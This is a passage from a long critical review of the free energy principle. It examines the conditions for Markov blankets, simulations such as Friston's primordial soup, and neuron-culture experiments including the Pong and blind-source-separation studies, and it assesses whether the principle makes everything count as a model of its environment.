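The requirement on solenoidal flow is much harder to meet, because it fails at the first stage. The solenoidal coupling between external and active states is proportional to *C*ₑₐ, the direct effect of active states on external states, and that between sensory and internal states is proportional to *C*ᵢₛ, the direct effect of sensory states on internal states. Removing the solenoidal terms requires setting both effects to zero. Every remaining coupling between different groups must also be symmetric, so if external states affect sensory states, sensory states must affect external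 states equally strongly. The looser condition proposed in the reply relaxes some of these symmetries, but it still rules out the two direct effects at this stage.

Organisms don't interact symmetrically with their surroundings. An eye responds to a passing car, for example, but the car doesn't respond to it. Aguilera and colleagues argue that such asymmetries are often how living things regulate the matter and energy they exchange with their surroundings, and how the inside comes to differ from the outside.

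Evidence from brains also counts against the symmetry requirement, but less directly. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Kringelbach and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings that violate *detailed balance*, the condition that every change of state is as frequent as its reverse. It also describes the complete wiring diagram of the fruit fly's brain, in which some neurons have many more outgoing connections than incoming ones and others have the opposite. The symmetry requirement concerns only couplings between the four groups, so an asymmetric network wholly within the internal states would not violate it. The evidence therefore counts against the requirement only where someone draws the blanket through the nervous system, as Friston and his colleagues do when they treat the retina as sensory and the visual cortex as internal.

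### Large and sparse systems

One defence is that small examples are unrepresentative. A cell has an enormous number of molecules, each of which interacts with only a few others. Perhaps Markov blankets become common in large, sparsely connected systems.

In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, a commentary on the weak-coupling results, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accepted that sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. They derived the conditions under which it does produce one when the steady state is Gaussian, a result that covers linear systems and some nonlinear ones. In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) relaxed the requirement to a *weak* blanket, which makes inside and outside nearly, rather than exactly, independent. He argued that sparse systems come closer to having one as their number of variables grows.

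A rough count shows why this is plausible. Suppose each of 10,000 variables takes input from ten others chosen at random. The chance that two given variables share an input is about 1 per cent, and with a million variables it is about 0.01 per cent. So a typical internal variable is almost unrelated to a typical external one. However, the number of pairs grows faster than the chance falls. If half of the 10,000 variables are inside and half are outside, about 250,000 pairs of internal and external variables still share an input. The inside as a whole may therefore share a good deal of information with the outside even if each pair contributes almost nothing, and the principle's claim is about the inside as a whole.

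Tests on particular models count against the idea that sparse coupling is enough to produce a Markov blanket. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (Friston, Heins and others, 2021) had reported a blanket in two Lorenz systems joined through one variable each, using an approximation to the equations. A Lorenz system is a set of three equations, originally a simplified model of convection, whose motion is chaotic. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López, Heins and Buckley, 2022) examined a pair of coupled Lorenz systems and a sparse network of on-off units with asymmetric couplings, and found that sparse connections did not guarantee a blanket in either model. The further the network was from equilibrium, the further it tended to be from having a blanket. This is a problem for a theory of living things, which stay far from equilibrium throughout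 their lives. The result carries some added weight because Heins had also helped to write the 2021 paper and the commentary defending sparse coupling. Still, results from two models don't establish how common near-blankets are in cells.

### An average that stays put

When a system meets every condition, the principle implies something about its average flow. Aguilera and colleagues ask how much this reveals about what the system does.

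According to the critique, the 2019 monograph and a later paper use one symbol for two different quantities. The first is the average velocity of the external states over all moments with a given blanket state. The second is the speed at which the average external state shifts as the blanket state changes. These can differ, just as a town's average age can stay at 40 for decades while every resident gets a year older each year. The free energy gradient gives the first quantity, but describing a system as revising its beliefs requires the second.

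In the bead example, when the middle bead is at 1, the external bead is on average at 0.8, where the forces on it balance. Its average velocity at such moments is therefore zero, as it is for every other position of the middle bead. But the middle bead tends to drift back towards its resting place, and the external bead's average position moves with it, even though the average flow is zero. Aguilera and colleagues find the same mismatch, to first order in the couplings, in every weakly coupled system that satisfies the ban on solenoidal flow. The average flow in these systems therefore does not predict where the belief will go next. In the paper's approximation, the average flow matches the movement of the average only if there is no noise and the agent observes the environment without affecting it.

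They also plotted the two quantities over time in simulated systems with random couplings of size 0.1. The variable driven by the average flow drifted like a random walk, because nothing corrected its accumulated errors, while the true average stayed near its resting value. The two still diverged when the noise was cut to a hundredth of its strength. In a two-variable example, the system spiralled in towards its resting point, but its flow, averaged at each value of one variable, pointed away from that point.

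Aguilera and colleagues reject the defence that inference emerges only on average, because even an average description should be informative about a system's behaviour. They compare it to saying that members of a species act, on average, to maximise the number of genes they pass on. This may be true of the population over a long period and still be useless for predicting what one animal, with its own history, will do next.

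The criticism does not apply to the weaker result of Da Costa and colleagues, that the average internal state for a given blanket state minimises free energy. That result locates the minimum without implying that anything moves towards it. But the synchronisation map it relies on is easy to obtain. Aguilera and colleagues show that in a linear system almost any set of variables can connect the averages of two others, whether or not it is a blanket. For example, at a given air temperature, a town has an average level of ice-cream sales and a lake has an average water temperature, so an observer can map one average to the other. The map would still exist if cold water put swimmers off ice cream, even though sales and water temperature would then no longer be independent given air temperature, as a blanket requires.

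### Remembering breaks the blanket

A squirrel buries a nut under one of two trees. A week later, snow covers everything and the view from its branch is the same whichever tree it chose, but the squirrel remembers the right tree nine times out of ten. Even given the current state of its eyes and muscles, its brain still carries 0.368 nats of information about where the nut is. A Markov blanket defined at one instant requires this remaining information to be zero.

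Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) made this objection in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argued that there is rarely a reason to expect inside and outside to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often a reason to expect them to be dependent. Remembering something means holding information about the world that the senses no longer supply, so a theory of the mind that requires this independence excludes memory, one of the mind's functions.

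The problem doesn't require a brain. Suppose that rain in the hills feeds a stream, and the stream feeds a pond. Treat the rain as external, the stream as sensory and the pond as internal, with no active states. Measure each from its average, with noise of equal strength (Γ = 1):

d*e*/d*t* = −*e* + noise

d*s*/d*t* = −*s* + 2*e* + noise

d*i*/d*t* = −*i* + 2*s* + noise

Rain reaches the pond only through the stream and nothing flows back, yet for a given level of the stream, the rain and the pond have a correlation of −0.21. The correlation is negative because a full pond indicates that the stream has been high for some time. More of the water now in the stream is therefore left over from earlier, and it is probably raining less than the stream alone would suggest. The best estimate of the rain from both levels is (5*s* − *i*)/11, which is slightly lower when the pond is full.

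| What the observer knows | Remaining variance of the rain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 |
| The stream now | 0.667 |
| The stream and the pond now | 0.636 |
| The whole past record of the stream | 0.618 |

The pond improves on the stream because it retains some of the stream's past, and it supplies about three-fifths of what the full record would add. By the data processing inequality, internal states can add to the blanket's information about the environment only if the instantaneous blanket does not hold exactly.

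### A blanket made of histories

The repair is to define the blanket over time. Virgo, Rosas and Biehl pointed out that, under mild assumptions, the internal and external states are independent given the whole history of the sensory and active states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) builds a version of the free energy principle on entire trajectories, or paths, instead of momentary states. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) describes this "path-tracking" as one of three ways of applying the principle. In path-tracking, the trajectory of the internal states encodes a belief about the trajectory of the external states.

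The independence has a short proof, which is easiest to follow in discrete time. Under the wiring condition, the next external and sensory states depend only on the present *e*, *s* and *a*, and the next active and internal states depend only on the present *s*, *a* and *i*. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Once the record of *s* and *a* is fixed, no factor in the product contains both external and internal states. The product therefore splits into one part for the external states and one for the internal states, which is what independence means.

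The proof assumes that the noise in the different groups of variables is independent. It also assumes that inside and outside were independent given the blanket at the start, or that the start was so long ago that it no longer matters. It does not require a Gaussian density, weak couplings, symmetry, the absence of solenoidal flow or even a steady state. The −⅔ system has a blanket over its history, though not at any instant. The squirrel also has one over its history, because its past sensations and movements account for everything its brain and the buried nut have in common.

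The data processing inequality still applies, but it is now a much weaker objection. The pond cannot contain more information about the rain than the stream's entire history does, but it can keep that information after the stream has changed. Internal states can therefore hold information that no present blanket state holds, which is a much better reason for locating a belief in them.

The earlier version attached the belief to an average that no system occupies at any one moment, and this version also has difficulty identifying what carries the belief. The expected level of the pond is one weighted sum of the stream's past levels, and the best estimate of the rain is a different weighted sum, which counts recent changes more heavily. A steady moderate flow and a short recent flood could lead to the same expected pond level but different estimates of the rain, so no rule can turn the expected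 level at one moment into the right estimate. An observer could work out the stream's history from the *whole history* of the expected pond level, and then estimate the rain correctly. But the pond has only its present level, so this version attaches the belief to a record that the system may not have kept.

A system with a good memory could do much better. To track the rain, an engineer would design an internal variable that is updated at each moment to match the best estimate, as navigation systems do when they combine a stream of readings into a running estimate of position. The history-based proof allows for such a variable but doesn't guarantee that one exists, because it sets a maximum on the information the internal state can carry about the outside but no minimum.

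### Which version holds, and for which systems

| Version of the claim | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The present internal state carries a belief that matches the posterior (2013) | Not in general, even when both blanket conditions hold |
| The average internal state minimises free energy, given the blanket | Gaussian steady states with exact independence and a synchronisation map |
| The average internal state moves down the free energy gradient | Not in general; among weakly coupled linear systems, to first order, only noiseless ones that observe without acting |
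| Inside and outside are independent given the blanket's whole history | Any system with the right wiring, independent noise and a suitable start |

Proponents now describe the principle in terms that mostly respect these limits. *On Bayesian mechanics*, by Ramstead and colleagues, calls it a modelling method that starts from a stipulated definition of a thing and applies to systems that meet it. The paper adds that the partition into inside, outside and blanket may not exist in a given case. But it also makes the much stronger claim that if something persists with a given structure, "it must encode or instantiate a statistical (generative) *model* of its environment". None of the results in the table establishes this for everything that persists. The second row comes closest, but it covers only systems that already have a special kind of steady state and an exact blanket.

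The result in the last row has the fewest conditions and requires almost no persistence. The wiring has to stay in place for as long as the history runs, but the system need not settle down, return to its usual states or resist being scattered. The proof would apply to an eddy that lasted ten seconds as well as to an animal that lived for ten years, provided that the eddy's boundary had the right wiring for those ten seconds. Friston originally argued that persistence itself makes a system look as if it infers, but this result, the most general now available, depends almost entirely on the wiring.

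## Simulations and experiments on living neurons

In 2013 Friston supplemented his proof with a simulation of what he called a primordial soup, to show that a blanket and apparent inference would emerge among simple parts that interact only over short distances. Since then, researchers have built an algorithm that searches data for blankets and have tested the theory's predictions on neurons grown in dishes.

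### The primordial soup

The soup contained 128 elements, analogous to large molecules. Each had a position, a velocity and three "electrochemical" variables that fluctuated chaotically according to the Lorenz equations. Elements less than one unit apart affected each other's chemistry. They also repelled each other strongly at close range, while a weaker force drew together elements whose chemistry was synchronised. Friction slowed them, and a pull towards the centre stopped them from scattering. Friston randomly picked a third of the elements and prevented them from affecting the chemistry of the others.

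With some settings the soup behaved like a gas or a crystal, and with others it had violent collisions that never died down. With most settings it settled into a constantly moving cluster after about 1,000 simulated seconds. Friston analysed a run of 2,048 seconds.

To find a blanket, he linked any two elements that had come within range of each other at least once in the last 256 seconds. He scored each element by how deeply it was embedded in the most interconnected part of this network, and took the eight with the highest scores as the internal states. The blanket consisted of the elements that affected the internal ones, were affected by them, or shared an effect with them. The remaining 82 elements were external. The internal elements sat close together, with the blanket around them.

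The simulation is weak evidence that a blanket emerged. Friston chose to look for eight internal elements, and his scoring would find eight in almost any network. The blanket surrounded them because he had defined it as their neighbours. He also checked only the couplings, and the right couplings do not guarantee that the internal and external elements are statistically independent given the blanket.

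### Did the inside predict the outside?

Friston then tested whether the chemistry of the internal elements could predict movements outside the blanket. He condensed the last 512 seconds of internal activity into 32 patterns and found the weighted combination that best matched the motion of each external element. As a control, he reversed the external motion in time, which preserves its general character but destroys any connection with the internal activity. Five of the 82 external elements scored higher than any score in the reversed data. The best-predicted element was the one furthest from the internal states.

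He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052, which is too low. That is the probability that six or more of the 82 elements would pass a fixed threshold, if each had a one-in-82 chance of passing. But the threshold was the highest of 82 chance scores, so it was not fixed. If the real and reversed scores were interchangeable, the probability that the top five of all 164 would be real is 82/164 × 81/163 × 80/162 × 79/161 × 78/160, or about 3 per cent. Even this may be too low, because neighbouring elements jostle each other and so tend to move together.

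"Predict" is also a generous word here, because the patterns included internal activity from up to 16 seconds after a movement as well as before it. Friston pointed to one large movement that the internal activity seemed to anticipate. But he also compared the effect to Huygens's pendulum clocks, which synchronized through tiny motions of the beam they hung from, and he asked whether the internal states were predicting external events or causing them.

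If the link is real, the internal elements carry mutual information about the external ones, but each of Huygens's clocks also carries mutual information about the other. The time-reversed control rules out coincidence but not coupling. A better control would have compared the internal elements with eight others from elsewhere in the soup, to test whether being behind a blanket mattered. Friston would also have needed to show that the link disappeared once the blanket's states were known, and that the belief assigned to the internal states matched the actual distribution of external states.

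In a final set of runs, he damaged the system by stopping the sensory, active or internal elements from affecting their neighbours' chemistry. The undamaged cluster kept its shape for another 512 seconds, but each damaged one fell apart. Friston took this as evidence that the system's dynamics maintain its structure. The dynamics do maintain it, but the force rule explains why without referring to inference. Elements attract each other only when their chemistry is in step, and elements that cannot influence their neighbours have trouble staying in step with them. In the undamaged soup, the elements Friston had silenced at the start had already drifted to the edge.

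### Finding blankets that move

Friston acknowledged that a system can have many Markov blankets. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, propose a way to choose among them. They point out that every element has a blanket at every instant, so having one does not make something an object. Other researchers had narrowed the choice by requiring a blanket to consist of the same parts throughout, but this excludes flames and waves. Beck and Ramstead instead choose the blanket that gives the simplest description of the whole system.

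Beck and Ramstead's algorithm starts with measurements of many small parts over time, such as the temperature at each point along a burning fuse. At each moment it labels each part as object, boundary or environment. A part's label can change, but a part labelled environment must become boundary before it can become object. Each label has a few summary variables, and the measurements of a part depend only on the summary variables for its current label. The object's and environment's variables can influence each other only through the boundary's. The algorithm estimates the labels from the summary variables, then the summary variables from the labels, and repeats, adjusting its equations as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

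| Simulated system | What the algorithm found |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, with five hanging balls | The moving balls are the object, the resting balls are the environment, and balls briefly become boundary when they collide |
| A burning fuse, measured at 200 points | The burning zone is the object, and its front and back edges are the boundary |
| A single point following the Lorenz equations | The point is object on one side of its path, environment on the other and boundary in between |
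| Particles that form a cell-like cluster | Five objects: a disordered state, two forms of membrane and two forms of nucleus |

The fuse result is an advance because Friston said in 2013 that a candle flame could not have a Markov blanket. On Newton's cradle, an older method that used fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.

However, Beck and Ramstead had no correct labels to compare against, and they judged the algorithm's labels largely by whether they matched human intuition. In a second common solution for the cradle, the algorithm labelled the resting balls as the boundary between a moving ball on the left and one on the right. On the fuse, it sometimes labelled the burned portion as the object, although those solutions scored worse. In the Lorenz example, a single point takes each label in turn, so the object and its environment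 never exist at the same time.

The algorithm also cannot discover that a system has no blanket, because it sets the direct influence between object and environment to zero before it starts. It minimises variational free energy with respect to its own probabilistic beliefs about the data, rather than any beliefs the flame has about the fuse. Beck and Ramstead find that the cradle's summary variables are highly correlated, which they consider consistent with internal variables representing the environment. But those variables belong to the fitted model, and the balls they summarise repeatedly collide, which could itself explain the correlation. Elsewhere they write, more carefully, that a blanket indicates "a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems—and nothing else".

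### Neurons connected to Pong

Living neurons offer a harder test than simulations, because the experimenter does not write their equations of motion. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew mouse and human cortical neurons on chips covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons, and the location and rate of stimulation indicated the ball's position. Firing in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down.

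When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, the culture received unpredictable stimulation at 5 pulses a second for four seconds, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to minimise free energy, the cultures should begin to avoid activity that led to unpredictable input, and so get better at hitting the ball.

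The researchers compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen over 399 sessions, including 101 with nine mouse cultures and 138 with eleven human cultures. The controls were chips containing only growth medium, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and simulations in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures that received the full game made significantly more hits per rally in the later period. They also outperformed all the controls in that period. The noise-driven paddle moved the most but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement alone does not explain the improvement. Kidney cells, which do not fire, also showed no learning.

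The evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The p-value given for the human cultures' improvement, about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent, although they came from only eleven cultures. The human cultures also started out worse than the medium-only and simulated controls, so part of their improvement was catching up.

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. One group received the unpredictable stimulation as before. For another, all stimulation stopped for the same length of time before the ball restarted in a random direction. In the last group, the ball bounced and play continued. Only the first group improved significantly over time, although the group whose stimulation stopped ended up ahead of the group with no feedback. The cultures therefore needed some consequence of missing as well as information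 about the ball.

It is less clear that the neurons were avoiding unpredictability. The stimulation after a hit differed from the stimulation after a miss in rate and duration as well as predictability, and Kagan and colleagues note that high firing rates are known to strengthen connections between neurons. A burst after each hit might therefore have reinforced whatever activity preceded it. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the number and strength of the pulses the same and varying only their predictability.

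Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the neurons' firing as a stand-in for average surprisal. It rose after unpredictable stimulation, as they had predicted, but it rose more after silence, which produced less learning. They suggest that the unpredictability of the input matters more than the entropy of the firing, and describe their results as supportive but not conclusive.

Much of the public criticism concerned the word "sentience". Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), a letter objecting to how the experiment had been described. Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used the word in a technical sense, much as the free energy literature uses "surprise" and "belief". They conceded that their introduction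 had left out earlier work the critics identified. The original paper had defined sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions". A thermostat arguably meets this definition too, so the finding of interest is the learning. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called the results unsurprising and described them as simple, though scientifically important, circuit responses.

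A newer study, *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (2025), compares the cultures with deep reinforcement learning, which trains artificial networks by reward. It uses the same apparatus, so it is a follow-up rather than an independent replication.

### Separating mixed signals

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, specified the generative model that their neurons were supposed to have and used it to make numerical predictions. The Pong experiment had not specified such a model.

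Thirty-two electrodes stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons. Two hidden sources, each on or off at random, determined the stimulation. Sixteen electrodes copied the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second source 25 per cent of the time, and the other sixteen did the reverse. When only the first source was on, about twelve electrodes in the first group and four in the second delivered a pulse. To respond to one source and not the other, a neuron had to combine many inputs. Each of the 100 training sessions used the same sequence of 256 patterns.

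Over the sessions, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others to the second. The change was smaller in cultures treated with APV, a drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening connections between neurons.

Isomura and colleagues described each culture as a simple network that adds up weighted inputs and fires more when the total is high. They had already shown mathematically that such a network minimises a quantity equivalent to variational free energy for a particular generative model. Under this equivalence, the firing represents a belief about which sources are on, the connection strengths a belief about how the sources are mixed, and the firing threshold a prior belief about how often a source is on. In simulations, learning suffered if the network's prior was 20 or 80 per cent instead of the correct 50. Drugs that made the real neurons less or more excitable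 also impaired learning. This fits the theory, although even without it a neuroscientist might expect a sedated or overexcited network to learn badly.

The main test used data from the first ten sessions to predict the other ninety. By the researchers' measures, the predicted connection strengths were within 4 per cent of the estimated ones, and the model predicted more than 80 per cent of the neurons' responses in the last session. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (2025), a review, calls this the most direct evidence yet for Bayesian inference in cultures.

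The agreement on connection strengths is weaker evidence than it seems, because Isomura and colleagues did not measure the connections. They calculated the "observed" strengths from the neurons' responses, using a formula that gives the strengths with the lowest free energy for those responses, so they had already assumed part of the theory.

The predictions of the responses are better evidence, but they were not entirely blind, because the researchers sorted electrodes by their average preference over all 100 sessions, including the ones to be predicted. If preferences had only drifted at random, this sorting would have grouped electrodes that happened to drift the same way, and each group would have appeared to learn. Drift cannot be the whole explanation, since the APV-treated cultures changed less. Comparing the theory's predictions with a forecast of no change after the tenth session,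 or with those of a rival learning rule, would show how much better the theory does. Testing new stimulus patterns would also be useful, because each session repeated the old ones.

Even a perfect prediction would be consistent with two descriptions of how the neurons learn. The learning rule strengthens a connection when input and response occur together, with a correction that keeps the strength within bounds. A neuroscientist could state and test this rule without mentioning beliefs. The rule and the free energy version are mathematically equivalent, so if one predicts the data, the other does too. The experiment supports the claim that these neurons behave as this inference scheme requires, which is more specific and informative than the claim that they minimise free energy in some way.

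Independent replication would strengthen that support. Many of the recordings came from *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation* (Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo, 2015), and only seven of the samples in the main condition were new. Isomura and Friston had also compared a culture's responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy* (2018). The three papers belong to one research programme, so their agreement is not three separate confirmations.

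### Persistence without learning

Neither experiment tested whether a system needs a model of its surroundings to persist. Cultures that received no feedback in Pong kept living and firing without learning the game, and the APV-treated cultures survived while learning less about the sources. Even the cultures that learned Pong seemed to relearn it in each session, so they apparently survived after losing what they had learned.

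A defender of the principle could reply that these cultures modelled something else, or that they inferred the sources from a poor prior. Isomura and colleagues give the second explanation for the failures of their overexcited and underexcited cultures. But if the principle fits both learning and failing to learn, then learning is not evidence for it. Isomura and colleagues accept that the principle can arguably describe any biological data, so they tested predictions from a specific model. This model is a process theory, an account of how a particular system does its inference. If the predictions had failed, Isomura and colleagues could have rejected the model and kept the principle.

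Neurons are also a poor sample for testing a claim about everything that persists, because they are specialised for learning. A test of the general claim would have to include things chosen only because they persist, such as oil droplets, whirlpools and dormant spores. It would also need a criterion for modelling that some of them could fail to meet.

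## Whether the claim makes everything a model

Critics doubt that the free energy principle could supply such a criterion. They argue that the principle seems to cover stones and beads on springs as well as bacteria, so calling a bacterium a model of its surroundings doesn't distinguish it from a stone. They also argue that no observation could be evidence against the claim if everything that persists counts as inferring its surroundings, whatever it does.

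Covering everything and being immune to counterexamples are separate faults. Newton's law of gravitation covers everything that has mass, but its predictions can fail, and its prediction for Mercury's orbit did fail slightly. The statement that triangles have three sides covers only triangles, but it can have no counterexample. The free energy principle has a problem if it covers everything and can have no counterexample.

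This charge need not conflict with the finding that the proofs cover very few systems. People use the same words for claims of very different strength, so one of these claims may be too broad while another is too narrow.

| | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | A Gaussian steady state | Anything that lasts long enough for someone to recognise it |
| Boundary | Inside and outside are exactly independent, given the blanket | Inside and outside are roughly independent |
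| Belief | The average internal state, through a synchronisation map | Any internal state that an observer can match with something outside |
| Coverage | A small class of mathematical systems | Almost everything, including stones |

Nobody has shown that a stone or a bacterium qualifies as a model of its environment on the strict reading. On the loose reading, a stone does qualify. Its surface separates its interior from the air, and the interior is usually warmer on warm days, so an observer can say that the temperature inside encodes a belief about the weather. This adds nothing to the statement that heat passes through stone. The objection that the claim makes everything a model is therefore fair against anyone who cites the proofs as support but uses the loose reading to apply the claim widely.

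### Two kinds of blanket

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 as an aid to calculation in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend directly on which. In a version of his standard example, a neighbour called John phones when he hears a burglar alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. The alarm and the tinnitus together form the Markov blanket of the phone call, although nothing physically surrounds the call. Once the states of both are known, knowing whether a burglar, cat or power surge set off the alarm doesn't help predict whether John will phone.

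In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is part of a model, from a "Friston blanket", which is a real boundary between a system and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, whose loss would destroy the system. They compare a Pearl blanket to a contour line on a map and a Friston blanket to a river in the landscape. They argue that writers on the free energy principle slide from one to the other. They quote a paper by Allen and Friston that says a blanket can describe a system's boundary, and a page later treats the boundary and the blanket as the same thing.

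"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" traces the slide from describing a model to describing the system itself to Friston's 2013 simulation of a soup. Friston derived the Markov blanket from a table of which elements influenced which. The table recorded only electrochemical influences and left out the mechanical forces between the elements, and a different cut-off for what counted as an influence would have produced a different table. The blanket was a property of the table, but Friston attributed it to the soup.

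Bruineberg and colleagues also show that a blanket can include things we wouldn't normally count as part of a system's boundary. As in the soup, a variable's blanket includes anything that shares a direct effect with it. In the knee-jerk reflex, for example, the internal state could be the brain's command to kick. Both that command and a doctor's hammer act on motor neurons in the spinal cord. If the neurons have fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the brain gave the command, so the hammer is part of the command's blanket and, if blankets are taken literally as boundaries, part of the patient's boundary.

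The diagram omits a step, because the hammer hits a tendon and only the stretched muscle sends a signal to the spinal cord. Adding the stretch to the diagram removes the hammer from the blanket, but this moves the boundary even though the patient and the doctor are the same as before. There is also no obvious place to stop adding detail. As the philosopher Michael Anderson has pointed out, there is always a cause still closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse, and few people would say that a person's surroundings begin there.

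In product design, this dependence on the modeller can be an advantage. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, adapts Beck and Ramstead's blanket-finding algorithm by adding penalties for boundaries that would fail a designer's requirements. When measurements of an object fit several kinds of boundary, the requirements determine which one the algorithm selects. If the measurements provide no information, the requirements alone determine the result. This may help someone design a cup, but it would be a poor way to discover where an organism ends.

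The criticism does not show that every Markov blanket exists only in the scientist's model. Whether one thing directly influences another is a matter of fact, which an experimenter can test by changing the first and observing the second. The independence proof for whole histories relies on such facts. The choice of variables is harder to defend, because the principle starts from a list of variables and gives no rule for choosing them.

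### Inference with a model and within one

Bruineberg and colleagues use the two kinds of blanket to separate two research programmes. In *inference with a model*, a scientist or an organism uses a model to work out something hidden. Their example is a study of how people look around a scene, in which neuroscientists used a computer model of the viewer to try to find out what generative model of the scene the viewer's brain used. They scored several candidates by how well each predicted brain recordings and eye movements, with a penalty for complexity. A candidate could score worse than the others, so the scientists could discover that a brain does *not* use a particular model.

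In *inference within a model*, a researcher represents a system and its surroundings as one network and takes the Markov blanket in that network to be the system's real edge. The system itself is then the model. We would need this approach to learn what bacteria and stones are, but it requires the further premise that the network matches the world in a way that isn't arbitrary.

Bruineberg and colleagues consider three versions of that premise. The first is that the world literally is a network of nested blankets, a bold metaphysical claim that the mathematics doesn't support. The second, a more modest realism, is that blankets represent real boundaries. But a realist must first justify choosing one network over its rivals, and after that the blanket adds little. The third is that the networks are useful tools. Bruineberg and colleagues don't object to this version, but adopting it means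 giving up the claim that doing the mathematics reveals where minds and organisms end.

The philosopher Mel Andrews had already argued for something close to the third option in a paper called *The Math Is Not the Territory*. On Andrews's account, the principle is a mathematical structure that scientists can interpret in various ways, and it is a mistake to demand evidence for the structure itself. Similarly, if a hydrologist's equations for a river are wrong, that doesn't refute the calculus they are written in. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can test the principle, but it also means that the principle's success in describing a system gives no reason to think the system embodies a model, just as the success of hydrology doesn't show that rivers do calculus. Gardner and Baulin, who both work at the Active Inference Institute, give a similar warning in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm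 a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025), saying that describing systems as literally performing inference risks attributing cognition where there may be only physical or statistical mechanisms.

### The steam-engine governor

James Watt's governor kept a steam engine running at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spun with the engine. When it sped up, they swung outwards and partly closed the steam valve, and when it slowed, they dropped and opened the valve again. Philosophers of mind have often used the governor as an example of skilful control without any internal representation. Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg chose it for that reason, and showed that an observer can describe it as performing active inference on a model of the engine.

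A simplified governor shows how such a redescription works. Suppose the engine should turn 60 times a minute, and the governor turns the valve at a rate proportional to the error. (Watt's version set the position of the valve instead.) With *v* for the engine's speed and *u* for how far the valve is open,

d*u*/d*t* = −*k*(*v* − 60)

Now say that the governor *predicts* a speed of 60, with a bell curve of variance *w* around it. Its free energy, if its belief about the speed is exact, is the surprisal of the actual speed:

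*F* = (*v* − 60)² / 2*w* + constant

Opening the valve raises the speed, so turning the valve in the direction that lowers *F* gives

d*u*/d*t* = −(*r*/*w*)(*v* − 60)

where *r* combines the valve's effect on the speed with how fast the descent is supposed to go. This is the original rule whenever *r*/*w* equals *k*. The governor now has a prediction and a prediction error, and it acts to make its prediction come true, but no part of the machine has changed.

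The redescription also leaves the observer to choose how "confident" the governor is in its prediction. If the engine speeds up to 66, free energy is 4.5 nats above its minimum when *w* is 4, but only 2 nats above it when *w* is 9. The valve moves in exactly the same way in both cases, provided that *r* is adjusted to match.

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has suggested looking for the systems that minimise the most free energy. Bruineberg and colleagues discuss this as a way to distinguish living or cognitive systems from everything else that has a blanket, but they object that the formula is too easy to satisfy. Researchers have applied it to the Earth's climate and to enzyme reactions, as well as to the governor. The simplified governor raises another problem for any such ranking, because the amount of free energy it removes depends on a variance that its behaviour doesn't determine.

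### The comparison with evolution

Hohwy also considered the charge of triviality. A researcher can look at what a person does, work backwards to expectations that would make it the best thing to do, and then claim that the brain had those expectations all along. If this works for any behavior, it explains nothing. Hohwy replies that evolutionary theory can be abused in the same way. Anyone can invent a story about how a trait helped an animal's ancestors, but biologists still accept natural selection because they have detailed evidence for it in particular cases. He recommends that brain researchers likewise appeal to an expectation only if they have independent evidence for it, as they do for people's expectation that light comes from above.

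This is a sound defence of particular theories of perception. The comparison with evolution is less helpful for the principle as a whole, because a trait can also spread by chance, without natural selection. Geneticists call this drift and have statistical tests to distinguish it from selection. For the comparison to hold, the free energy principle would need an equivalent of drift, a way for a thing to persist without minimising free energy.

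Hohwy says a creature would be a counterexample to the principle if it kept itself within a limited range of states without adjusting its internal states or acting on the world. He notices that a rock seems to fit this description, and mentions that the principle could be restricted to systems that keep moving through the whole range of their usual states. That would exclude the rock but not a bead on a spring in warm water, which keeps visiting all its usual positions. Other defenders are willing to say that stones infer, so if Hohwy has to exclude stones to save the principle, he and they are defending different claims.

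### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Markov Blanket Trick* that the principle is just a way of extending Bayesian inference to every subject. The trick is to find a Markov blanket around something and then treat whatever is inside as inferring whatever is outside. They say the principle's generality comes from the blanket, not from any discovery about how organisms or brains work.

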